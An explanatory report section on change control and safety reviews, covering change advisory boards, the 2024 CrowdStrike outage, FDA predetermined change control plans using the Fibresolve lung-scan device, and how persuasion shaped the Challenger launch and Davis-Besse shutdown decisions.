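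Many regulations and industry standards, including the card industry's security standard, require separation of duties: someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no single person controls the whole process. DORA agrees with this aim and argues that peer review meets it, provided the system records who approved what. Peer review does meet the written requirement, but a teammate who shares the author's manager and deadline is not an independent reviewer. A change board can include people with no stake in the release.

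Boards also coordinate work across teams. A peer reviewer can judge a change well without knowing that another department plans to shut down the system that change depends on. Software can do part of this coordination. In the process Drucker describes, every change needs a risk assessment and must have no unapproved conflicts with other changes, but only very high-risk changes need a formal review. DORA recommends that boards keep coordinating work and decide questions such as whether an early launch justifies the business risk.

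The third job is to keep an audit trail. LaunchDarkly's *Why heavy change management exists in the first place* points out that software updates are only a fraction of what a board oversees. The rest may include replacing network equipment or changing a supplier, which, unlike code changes, leave no automatic record. LaunchDarkly sells tools for releasing software without a heavy approval process, so it has little reason to overstate the value of boards.

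*The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, also reports survey evidence that effective change management correlated strongly with availability, the share of time that systems are up and running. But sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the failure rate. Together with the result in *Accelerate* on high-risk changes, this suggests that the main mistake is sending boards too many changes.

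### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports. CrowdStrike had a careful staged process for releasing code changes, but the update did not go through it because the company classed the update as configuration data.

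CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updating it:

| | Sensor code | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The program itself | Rules for recognising suspicious behaviour |
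| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests of each version | Automatic validation of each rule, with a stress test only for each new type |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters, then everyone | No staged release |
| Customer's control | Could stay one or two versions behind | No such choice |

The fault began with a new type of rule that CrowdStrike added to the sensor in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the automated tests, and the rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.

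One of two new rules released on 19 July had a specific value to match in that field. The program that validated rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it passed the rule. When the sensor tried to read the 21st input, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. (CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the same mismatch the other way round, with a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21.)

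CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

It would have been better for CrowdStrike to choose how to release the update based on what it could do if it was wrong, rather than on whether it was code. The update was not code, as CrowdStrike said, but both kinds of update fed a program running in the kernel, and an error in either could stop the computer. The stored limit on an aircraft's control surface should be screened in the same way.

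The usual argument for a faster route is a good one, since security companies have to respond to new attacks before they spread. But the July update was part of regular operations and collected data on possible new attack techniques. It took the fast route because of its file type, and nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that it was urgent.

A change advisory board would probably not have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike update. Detection rules are an obvious candidate for the standard route, which bypasses the board, and a board that did review the update would have seen a routine change of a type that had worked several times before. CrowdStrike cites those earlier releases as one reason it trusted the new one, although none of them had used the 21st field. A peer reviewer might also have missed the fault, since the new rule correctly used a field listed in the definition.

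A canary release would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because an affected sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of event. So would a single test with a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's remedies included both measures, but not an approval committee. The company began testing every new rule and releasing rules in stages, with time between stages to watch for problems. It also gave customers more control over when they received updates, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

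### How to judge a board

Four figures from a company's own records give a fair idea of whether its board is doing anything useful.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to find. The boards in the FCA's review approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some had not rejected a single one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA suggested that such boards might be doing "flight control", meaning they scheduled changes more than they tested them. A low rate can also mean that teams prepare well because they expect hard questions. To tell the difference, an assessor should count the changes the board delayed or altered, and ask for a recent example of a fault it found.

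The average time a board spends on each change shows whether a real review was possible. If a board gets through 60 changes in a 90-minute meeting, it spends an average of 90 seconds on each. That may be enough to spot a scheduling conflict, but not to question a test result. The usual remedy is to move low-risk changes to the standard route so that the board has more time for the rest.

The share of changes classed as emergencies helps show whether staff are avoiding the normal route. A rising share may mean that the board is too slow and that teams have learned to call things urgent. It may instead reflect old technology, which the FCA linked to more emergency changes. An assessor can check a sample of emergency changes to see what would have happened if each had waited for the next meeting. DORA advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too.

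The failure rate should be calculated separately for each route. In the FCA's data, emergency changes failed slightly less often than average, at 1.5%. The FCA was not sure why, but suggested that people may take more care in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when the change is made. Major changes failed more often, at 3.8%, but they are also more complex, so the higher rate does not show that boards made them worse. A fair test compares changes of similar risk that took different routes.

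Small organisations will struggle to do this. A company would need about 1,200 changes on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 3.8% to 1.9% at the usual 5% significance level. A small company can still investigate individual failures and ask whether the route had a check that could have caught them. It should also record how much harm each failure did, since the CrowdStrike update would be only one failed change in a simple count.

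## Approving future changes to medical software in advance

Retraining a machine-learning device on data from new patients can often improve it. But in the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for a limited set of later changes when it applies to sell the device. As in the standard route through a change advisory board, a type of change is approved once, in advance. The plan also sets the test that each new version must pass.

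### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C (21 U.S.C. 360e-4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices that reach the market through premarket approval, which the riskiest devices need, or through clearance, which is enough for many others. To get clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. On both routes, a change that would normally need a new application does not need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has accepted.

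The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to fix it in an update. Section 515C also requires a company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, not with later versions made under the plan. Otherwise, quality could decline gradually, with each new product slightly worse than a predicate that had already become worse through updates.

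The FDA first proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) pointed out that the proposal had no specific requirements for the testing protocol, which was supposed to be the agency's main tool for keeping modified devices safe. The FDA has since filled much of that gap with guidance it finalized in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

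### The three parts of a plan

In its December 2024 edition, the FDA asks for a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, lists the same three parts in its summary of the August 2025 edition.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often the maker expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes, so that its staff can review them efficiently. Ten independent modifications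 could be combined to produce 1,024 versions of the device, counting the original.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The maker should set its pass marks in advance, keep the test data away from the model's developers, and compare each new version with the original device and the most recent version. The protocol also covers how the maker will inform users and monitor the device after release.

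The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The owner of a nuclear plant never has to add up small increases in dose in this way.

### An update to a lung-scan device

Fibresolve, from the California company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In 2024 the FDA authorised it and a plan for future changes through a third route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device and has its own section of the Act. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how version 2 went through that plan. The paper lists Imvaria among its authors' affiliations.

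| Part of the plan | What applied to version 2 |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan |
| Training data | The patients used to develop version 1, more than 2,000 in all, with the extra information available for 63% of cases |
| Test set | A locked set of 300 other patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had the disease |
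| Fixed pass marks | Sensitivity significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80% |
| Comparison with version 1 | Evidence that neither measure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

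The test therefore does not show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only evidence that it was not much worse, and the results easily provided that. The update did little to fix the device's main weakness, since both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

The 10-point margin is open to question. Imvaria derived it from the lower end of the uncertainty range around version 1's results. By that reasoning, a smaller original study would have justified a looser margin, because its uncertainty range would have been wider. Ten points of sensitivity is about eight of the 83 patients, so a series of updates, each slightly worse than the one before, could do real harm. Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Fibresolve's fixed pass marks and the FDA's advice to compare every version with the original both limit it.

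### Failed tests and changes outside the plan

If version 2 had missed a pass mark, Imvaria should have recorded the failure and kept version 1 in use. The FDA allows a maker to repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted data file might qualify. The exception is reasonable, but the maker has to judge its own failed test when it most wants to release the update.

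A change can also fall outside the plan if the maker did not list it or did not follow the protocol. The FDA's guidance illustrates this with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays close to the original device's | A claim that the monitor can predict a crisis before it starts |
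| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a listed group of patients, tested as the protocol describes | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung |

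The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan lists the change, and the new model may be excellent, but the maker judged the model by a different standard from the one the FDA had accepted. The nuclear rule on methods of evaluation guards against the same problem.

The intensive-care example could matter for Fibresolve. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite research in which a version of the software predicted deaths from a wider group of lung diseases. To market Fibresolve for that purpose, Imvaria would probably need to submit a new application, even if the model barely changed.

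If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally in breach of federal law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The maker also can't loosen the plan on its own, because changing a pass mark normally requires a new application too.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The share across all years is probably lower, since section 515C dates only from the end of 2022. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports a total of more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025.

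Little published research seems to examine whether the plans are any good, and such research would be hard for outsiders to do. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but makers can withhold trade secrets. The summaries also often omit more basic facts. Only 26 of the 168 summaries included patients' race or ethnicity, so a reader usually cannot tell whether the test patients resembled those who will use the device.

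### The European Union's rule

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems in general. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

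*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) identifies a possible contradiction, because a learning system's changes might be exempt under Article 43 and still affect compliance, which is part of the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3. Article 3(23) reduces this conflict by excluding changes planned in the first assessment. It is harder to settle how precise the advance description has to be. The Act requires details of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but not specifically a locked test set or a rule for failed tests. Medical devices also come under separate EU device law, which has its own rules on changes.

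Other regulators may follow the American model more closely. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans and what manufacturers should include in them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### The advantage of deciding early

A device maker and the FDA agree on a pass mark before anyone has a finished update to defend. If a retrained model later misses the mark by a point, its advocate can't get it through just by persuading a colleague that the mark was too strict. By contrast, when Boeing's engineers strengthened MCAS, the company already had a promise to defend, because it had told customers that pilots would need little extra training. Setting the pass mark in advance could also help an AI developer that expects to retune a misuse classifier many times.

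The FDA can also reject a plan and still authorise the device. Rejection therefore harms the maker less than it would if the device's authorisation depended on the plan, which should make it easier for a reviewer to insist on narrower bounds.

However, the maker still writes the first draft of the plan and benefits from wide bounds, while the reviewer has to assess models that do not exist yet. A permission to "retrain the model to improve performance" would cover almost anything. The FDA gives a patient's age as an example of an input that a plan may add, but Imvaria also added a new kind of neural network to Fibresolve and keeps its full design secret. Fibresolve's bounds are hard to judge from outside because the published account does not show how many other designs the plan would have allowed.

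If the plan's bounds are too wide, later reviews may not correct them. The maker tests and approves each update under its own quality system and is not required to use an outside reviewer. When the maker next applies to the FDA, it should summarise its changes, but the agency does not intend to re-examine whether those made under the plan were adequate.

### How a fixed test wears out

A test set becomes less reliable each time a maker uses it to choose between models. Suppose a maker tried 20 retrained models on Fibresolve's 300 test patients, and none was really better than version 1. If their scores varied independently, and by about as much as the comparison between versions 1 and 2 implies, the best of the 20 would on average look about five points more sensitive, which is more than version 2's measured gain of 3.6 points. The paper describes a single planned modification, and nothing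 in it suggests that Imvaria chose between models this way. But version 2 was tested on the same patients as version 1, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

Test data also gets outdated as scanners, treatments and patients change. The registries and trials behind Fibresolve's test set collected their cases between 2005 and 2018, so even the newest were about eight years old when the results for version 2 came out. A model that does badly on current scans could pass an old test set, and one that would do better on them could fail. A maker can keep the old cases for comparison and add new ones that its developers have never seen. It should schedule these additions in the original plan, because a maker that chooses new test cases after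 a failure could choose easier ones.

Devices that generate text are harder to test because there may be no single correct answer. Fibresolve could be tested against a diagnosis, which surgical tissue supported for 94.7% of its test patients. The maker of a device that drafts medical advice may have to use a language model to grade the answers, and replacing that judge could change the results even if the device stayed the same. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says the FDA's discussion paper extends the requirement for independent adjudicators to language models but does not settle what evidence should support an update chosen using such a judge. The article proposes that the maker document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update.

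## Signs that persuasion is deciding a safety review

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, hours after its contractor's engineers had recommended waiting for warmer weather. In November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for an inspection, then dropped it about two weeks later. Both organisations had formal review procedures, and in both, qualified people raised a serious concern in time to act on it. The launch was colder and the inspection later than earlier safety judgements had assumed, although neither decision changed any hardware.

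### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against burning gas, with the second as a backup. The main account of what went wrong is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

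In 1977 a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring out of contact with the metal. A Marshall engineer wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In 1980 NASA nevertheless rated the joint 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. Marshall removed the R in December 1982 after further tests. The joint then no longer met NASA's rule that such parts must survive a single failure, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still had the old rating long afterwards.

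The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted the difference as a safety margin. In June 1985, inspectors took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. Its first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the gas had also eroded the backup ring.

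### A constraint waived six times

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July 1985 by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint blocked launches until engineers had solved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the commission that in practice he had to present the latest data before each flight and show that it was within past experience. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Five of the six came back with signs of heat, soot or erosion at a booster seal.

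Marshall was supposed to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center, but neither they nor the responsible official at headquarters knew of this one.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the tracking system had marked the problem closed by mistake. He said the constraint was left out of Challenger's readiness review because of that entry. However, the entry dates from 23 January 1986, eight days after the main review on 15 January, when the system showed only that Thiokol had asked for closure.

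The constraint formally covered the nozzle joint, but a field joint, which workers assemble at the launch site, failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the April flight should have cast doubt on the erosion analysis for both types of joint.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had been at 53°F, and more soot had got past the first O-ring of a field joint on that flight than on any other. Thiokol had also tested whether a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a gap opened. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

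Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told Marshall in a teleconference that evening that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The best argument against Lund was that another flight had leaked soot at 75°F. Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

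Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that the company now called the temperature data inconclusive.

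Lund's explanation shows most clearly how the burden of proof had moved. According to the Rogers Commission, he said that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but had tried that night to prove that the motor would not work. It could not prove this because earlier flights with damaged seals had come back safely. Under that standard, a risk has to be close to certain before it can stop a launch.

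Under the usual standard, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, and the data was more conclusive than it looked. The managers left out the undamaged flights and compared only those with seal damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission included all the flights, it counted damage on all four at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The commission chose that dividing line after the accident, so the figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but nobody on the call had made the comparison.

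After Thiokol gave its new recommendation, Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Neither he nor Mulloy told the officials with final authority over the launch that the engineers had objected. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

### Two explanations of the decision

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

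The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She argues that managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time engineers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and recorded the decision in the usual way. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its original expectations as normal.

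Much of the commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's account. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in the earlier decisions, and after the cold flight of January 1985 the company called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the temperatures already tried. But normalisation does not explain why Marshall failed to report the launch constraint as the rules required, or why the burden of proof switched in a single evening.

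If the commission's account is right, a reviewer might catch the problem by looking for suppressed warnings and broken reporting rules. But if Vaughan is right, all the paperwork could be in order, and the reviewer would have to compare the latest decision with the original design instead of with the previous decision.

The commission's findings don't show that the managers who supported the launch believed the joint would fail and hid it. The most doubtful statement was Mulloy's later testimony that everyone had known about the seal problem and that the readiness record showed it. The commission found no mention of the problem in that record. Earlier, an 18-page analysis that mentioned cold had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached headquarters, and the chart's omission of cold misled senior officials, whether or not anyone intended it to.

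### Davis-Besse and the December deadline

The steel lid of a pressurised-water reactor, called the vessel head, is about six inches thick, and dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through it. Early in 2001 another plant found cracks running around its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

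FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. According to the NRC inspector general's report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the company said that earlier inspections and its own analyses showed the plant was safe. It also cited the cost of an extra shutdown, the winter electricity supply, a shortage of specialists and equipment, and the additional radiation inspectors would receive.

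NRC staff were not convinced, because FirstEnergy's photographs of the vessel head were too poor to support its case and inspections had found cracked nozzles at all six other reactors of the same make. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 most susceptible plants whose operator had not settled the matter with the NRC. On 16 November, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft shutdown order. In his covering memo, he called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past 31 December without the inspection.

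The weak point in the order was its date, which NRC staff had chosen to give plants five months to arrange inspections. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe in early January than on 31 December, the staff had no good answer. The question was fair, but it had no bearing on whether the plant needed an inspection. The inspector general thought that defending the date had overshadowed the staff's original safety concern.

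Around 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked what measures might persuade the agency not to issue it. The company sent a list that afternoon. It offered to shut down on 16 February, the earliest date replacement fuel could arrive, and until then to run the reactor slightly cooler, do less maintenance on safety systems while the plant was running, and give operators more training.

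The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people voted for the order. They then voted on whether a nozzle ejection or another significant safety event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. But someone could agree with that and still believe that FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. The director spoke to the three dissenters, who told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order.

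NRC staff then told the commissioners' assistants that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles for such cases, but that the plant could still run safely until February. The NRC did not write out its full reasons until December 2002.

### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February. Five of its 69 nozzles had cracks, none worse than the NRC staff had predicted. During repairs, workers found a much more dangerous problem: leaking boric acid, which plants add to the cooling water, had eaten through the full six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's water. The lining had begun to bulge and was not designed to withstand the pressure, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

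The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the NRC had informally begun to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough.

The NRC's chairman rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed a company to justify a later date, that the staff had agreed unanimously on the safety question, and that their predictions about the cracks had been right. Nobody at the meeting had known about the hole. He accepted, however, that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's measures better.

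Meserve is right that the hole does not show the staff misjudged the cracks, but six weeks without an accident is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. GAO found faults in the decision that did not depend on hindsight. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used guidance meant for licence amendments and did not always follow it. Its risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts.

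### Error and deception at Davis-Besse

The NRC's errors appear to have been honest mistakes. One of its inspectors saw rust and boric acid on the vessel head during the 2000 shutdown but did not recognise what they meant. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, notes that the agency later accepted that its work during that shutdown showed an "institutional failure". The director's account of the order is less clear. He told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director raising that doubt.

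FirstEnergy's conduct was worse. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC inspection team found that signs of the corrosion dated from at least 1998 and that several chances to identify it had been missed. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution. It acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC when they argued that the plant could safely run past the deadline.

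The NRC also barred David Geisen, a manager at the plant, from nuclear work for at least five years. In *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production*, his lawyers asked for the full investigation report. Juries convicted Geisen and an engineer of deceiving the NRC but acquitted a contractor. An NRC licensing board later lifted Geisen's ban because most of its members were not persuaded that he had known his statements were false.

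It took years to establish even this much about what FirstEnergy's staff knew, and a reviewer in November 2001 had only days. But the reviewer could have seen that the question changed between the two votes, that there were no written reasons, and that the fuel delivery date was important.

### Seven signs to check

A reviewer can look for the following signs without deciding whether anyone is acting in bad faith. None of them proves that a decision is wrong.

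| Sign | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves a change or problem into a less serious class | The dated history of its classification, with the evidence for each move | New evidence lowered the risk, or someone fixed the fault |
| People who want to wait have to prove danger | The standard in the written rule, beside the question the meeting decided | The rule already put the burden on them |
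| Past waivers become the reason for the next | The waiver log, with the reason given each time | The earlier operation tested the same hazard under equally hard conditions |
| One large change arrives as several small ones | Shared budgets, designs or dates, and a running total against the original baseline | The changes are independent, or the owner is testing them in stages |
| The test changes along with the system | Version histories of the system, the test and the pass mark | The old test was faulty or could not measure the new design |
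| A deadline serves as a reason | Messages and approval papers that cite a launch, delivery or contract date | Delay would itself create a danger |
| Dissent is missing from the final record | Attendance lists, early drafts and first votes, beside the final memo | New evidence changed the dissenters' minds |

**Reclassification.** When a problem or a change is moved to a less serious class, the reviewer should ask what changed in the equipment or in the evidence about it. The rating of Challenger's booster seal became more serious in 1982, but the seal problem was also downgraded in less conspicuous ways. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so managers in Houston received no anomaly reports about it. Then someone marked the seal problem as closed, although it was listed as a constraint on launch. Thiokol gave 17 reasons for closing it, none of which was a working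 repair. San Onofre's description of its new steam generators as "a replacement in-kind" had an effect similar to a downgrade.

**Burden of proof.** Sometimes the burden properly falls on the person who wants to stop. For example, a regulator needs legal grounds to suspend a licence. But a rule should assign the burden before the disagreement begins. NASA's contractors had to certify that their equipment was ready, and the NRC, in its bulletin, asked operators to justify any delay. In both cases the written rule put the burden on those who wanted to go ahead.

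**Repeated waivers.** Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next seem less risky. A short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 39% chance of disaster, six in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. With a 12% chance of disaster on each flight, all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster would succeed about as often. None of those flights had been colder than 53°F, so they were even weaker evidence that a launch near freezing would be safe. A waiver is easier to defend if each renewal cites new evidence that the problem is shrinking.

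**Splitting.** NASA's acceptance of erosion is the closest either case comes to deliberately splitting a change, though it isn't a clear example. NASA compared each flight's damage with earlier damage, not with the original expectation of none. Software teams often have good reasons to split changes, such as being able to test and reverse each part. One way to check whether a split is legitimate is to ask whether the owner would be content to stop after any step. If the second step is pointless without the fifth, a reviewer should assess them together.

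**Changing the test.** Marshall and Thiokol raised the air pressure in their leak check from 50 pounds per square inch to as much as 200, because at low pressure the protective putty in the joint could hide a bad ring. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As the pressure in the nozzle joint's check rose from 50 to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damage to that joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. To tell whether a system improved or its test got easier, a reviewer can ask for results from the old and new versions of the system on both the old and new tests.

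**Deadlines.** The simplest check is to remove the date and see whether the rest of the case still justifies approval. FirstEnergy's point about radiation doses to inspectors would still count, because it concerns safety and the NRC could have quantified it, but the cost of a second shutdown would not. At NASA, two officials said the 1983 waiver was approved so that the next shuttle could fly, although the official who signed it denied any connection.

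**Missing dissent.** *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical report on Davis-Besse, quotes the NRC staff's announcement that they had reached their judgement after "considerable deliberation". The inspector general could not obtain an attendance list for the meeting or any record of the discussion, and learned of the three votes for the order from interviews. At Thiokol, one manager signed the final recommendation, and Marshall's director said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. If opposition disappears during a review, the reviewer should ask the people who objected what evidence changed their minds. Boisjoly and Thompson still opposed the launch, but stopped arguing because they could see that nobody was listening.

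## Making a safety review harder to sway

A reviewer who notices that the burden of proof has moved still has to object, often close to a deadline. An organisation can also design its review in advance so that a skilled advocate has less influence over the result. The table lists six common protections, some supported by experiments and others only by a few accidents.

| Protection | How it helps | What it costs |
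|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before the proposal | The advocate cannot argue for an easier test | Good changes that nobody foresaw may fail |
| A written case, read without the advocate | The reviewer can check each claim at a comfortable pace | Simple questions take longer to settle |
| Reviewers with their own budget and managers | Refusing a change does not put the reviewer's own project at risk | Extra specialists, who may lose touch with the work |
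| A reviewer who must argue against the change | Someone looks for the calculation nobody did | Days of skilled work, and sometimes only a show of opposition |
| Protected dissent | Objections reach the person who decides | Delay, including over minor disputes |
| Later audit of approvals | Wrong decisions and bad habits come to light | The change has already taken effect |

### Fixed criteria and written cases

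The Challenger launch shows the value of fixed criteria. Thiokol's engineers had no agreed minimum temperature for the shuttle's seals, so they had to propose one the night before the launch, and NASA could object to the timing as well as the evidence. Because a fixed criterion can be wrong, the organisation also needs a way to correct it, but should do so separately from any proposal that would benefit from the change.

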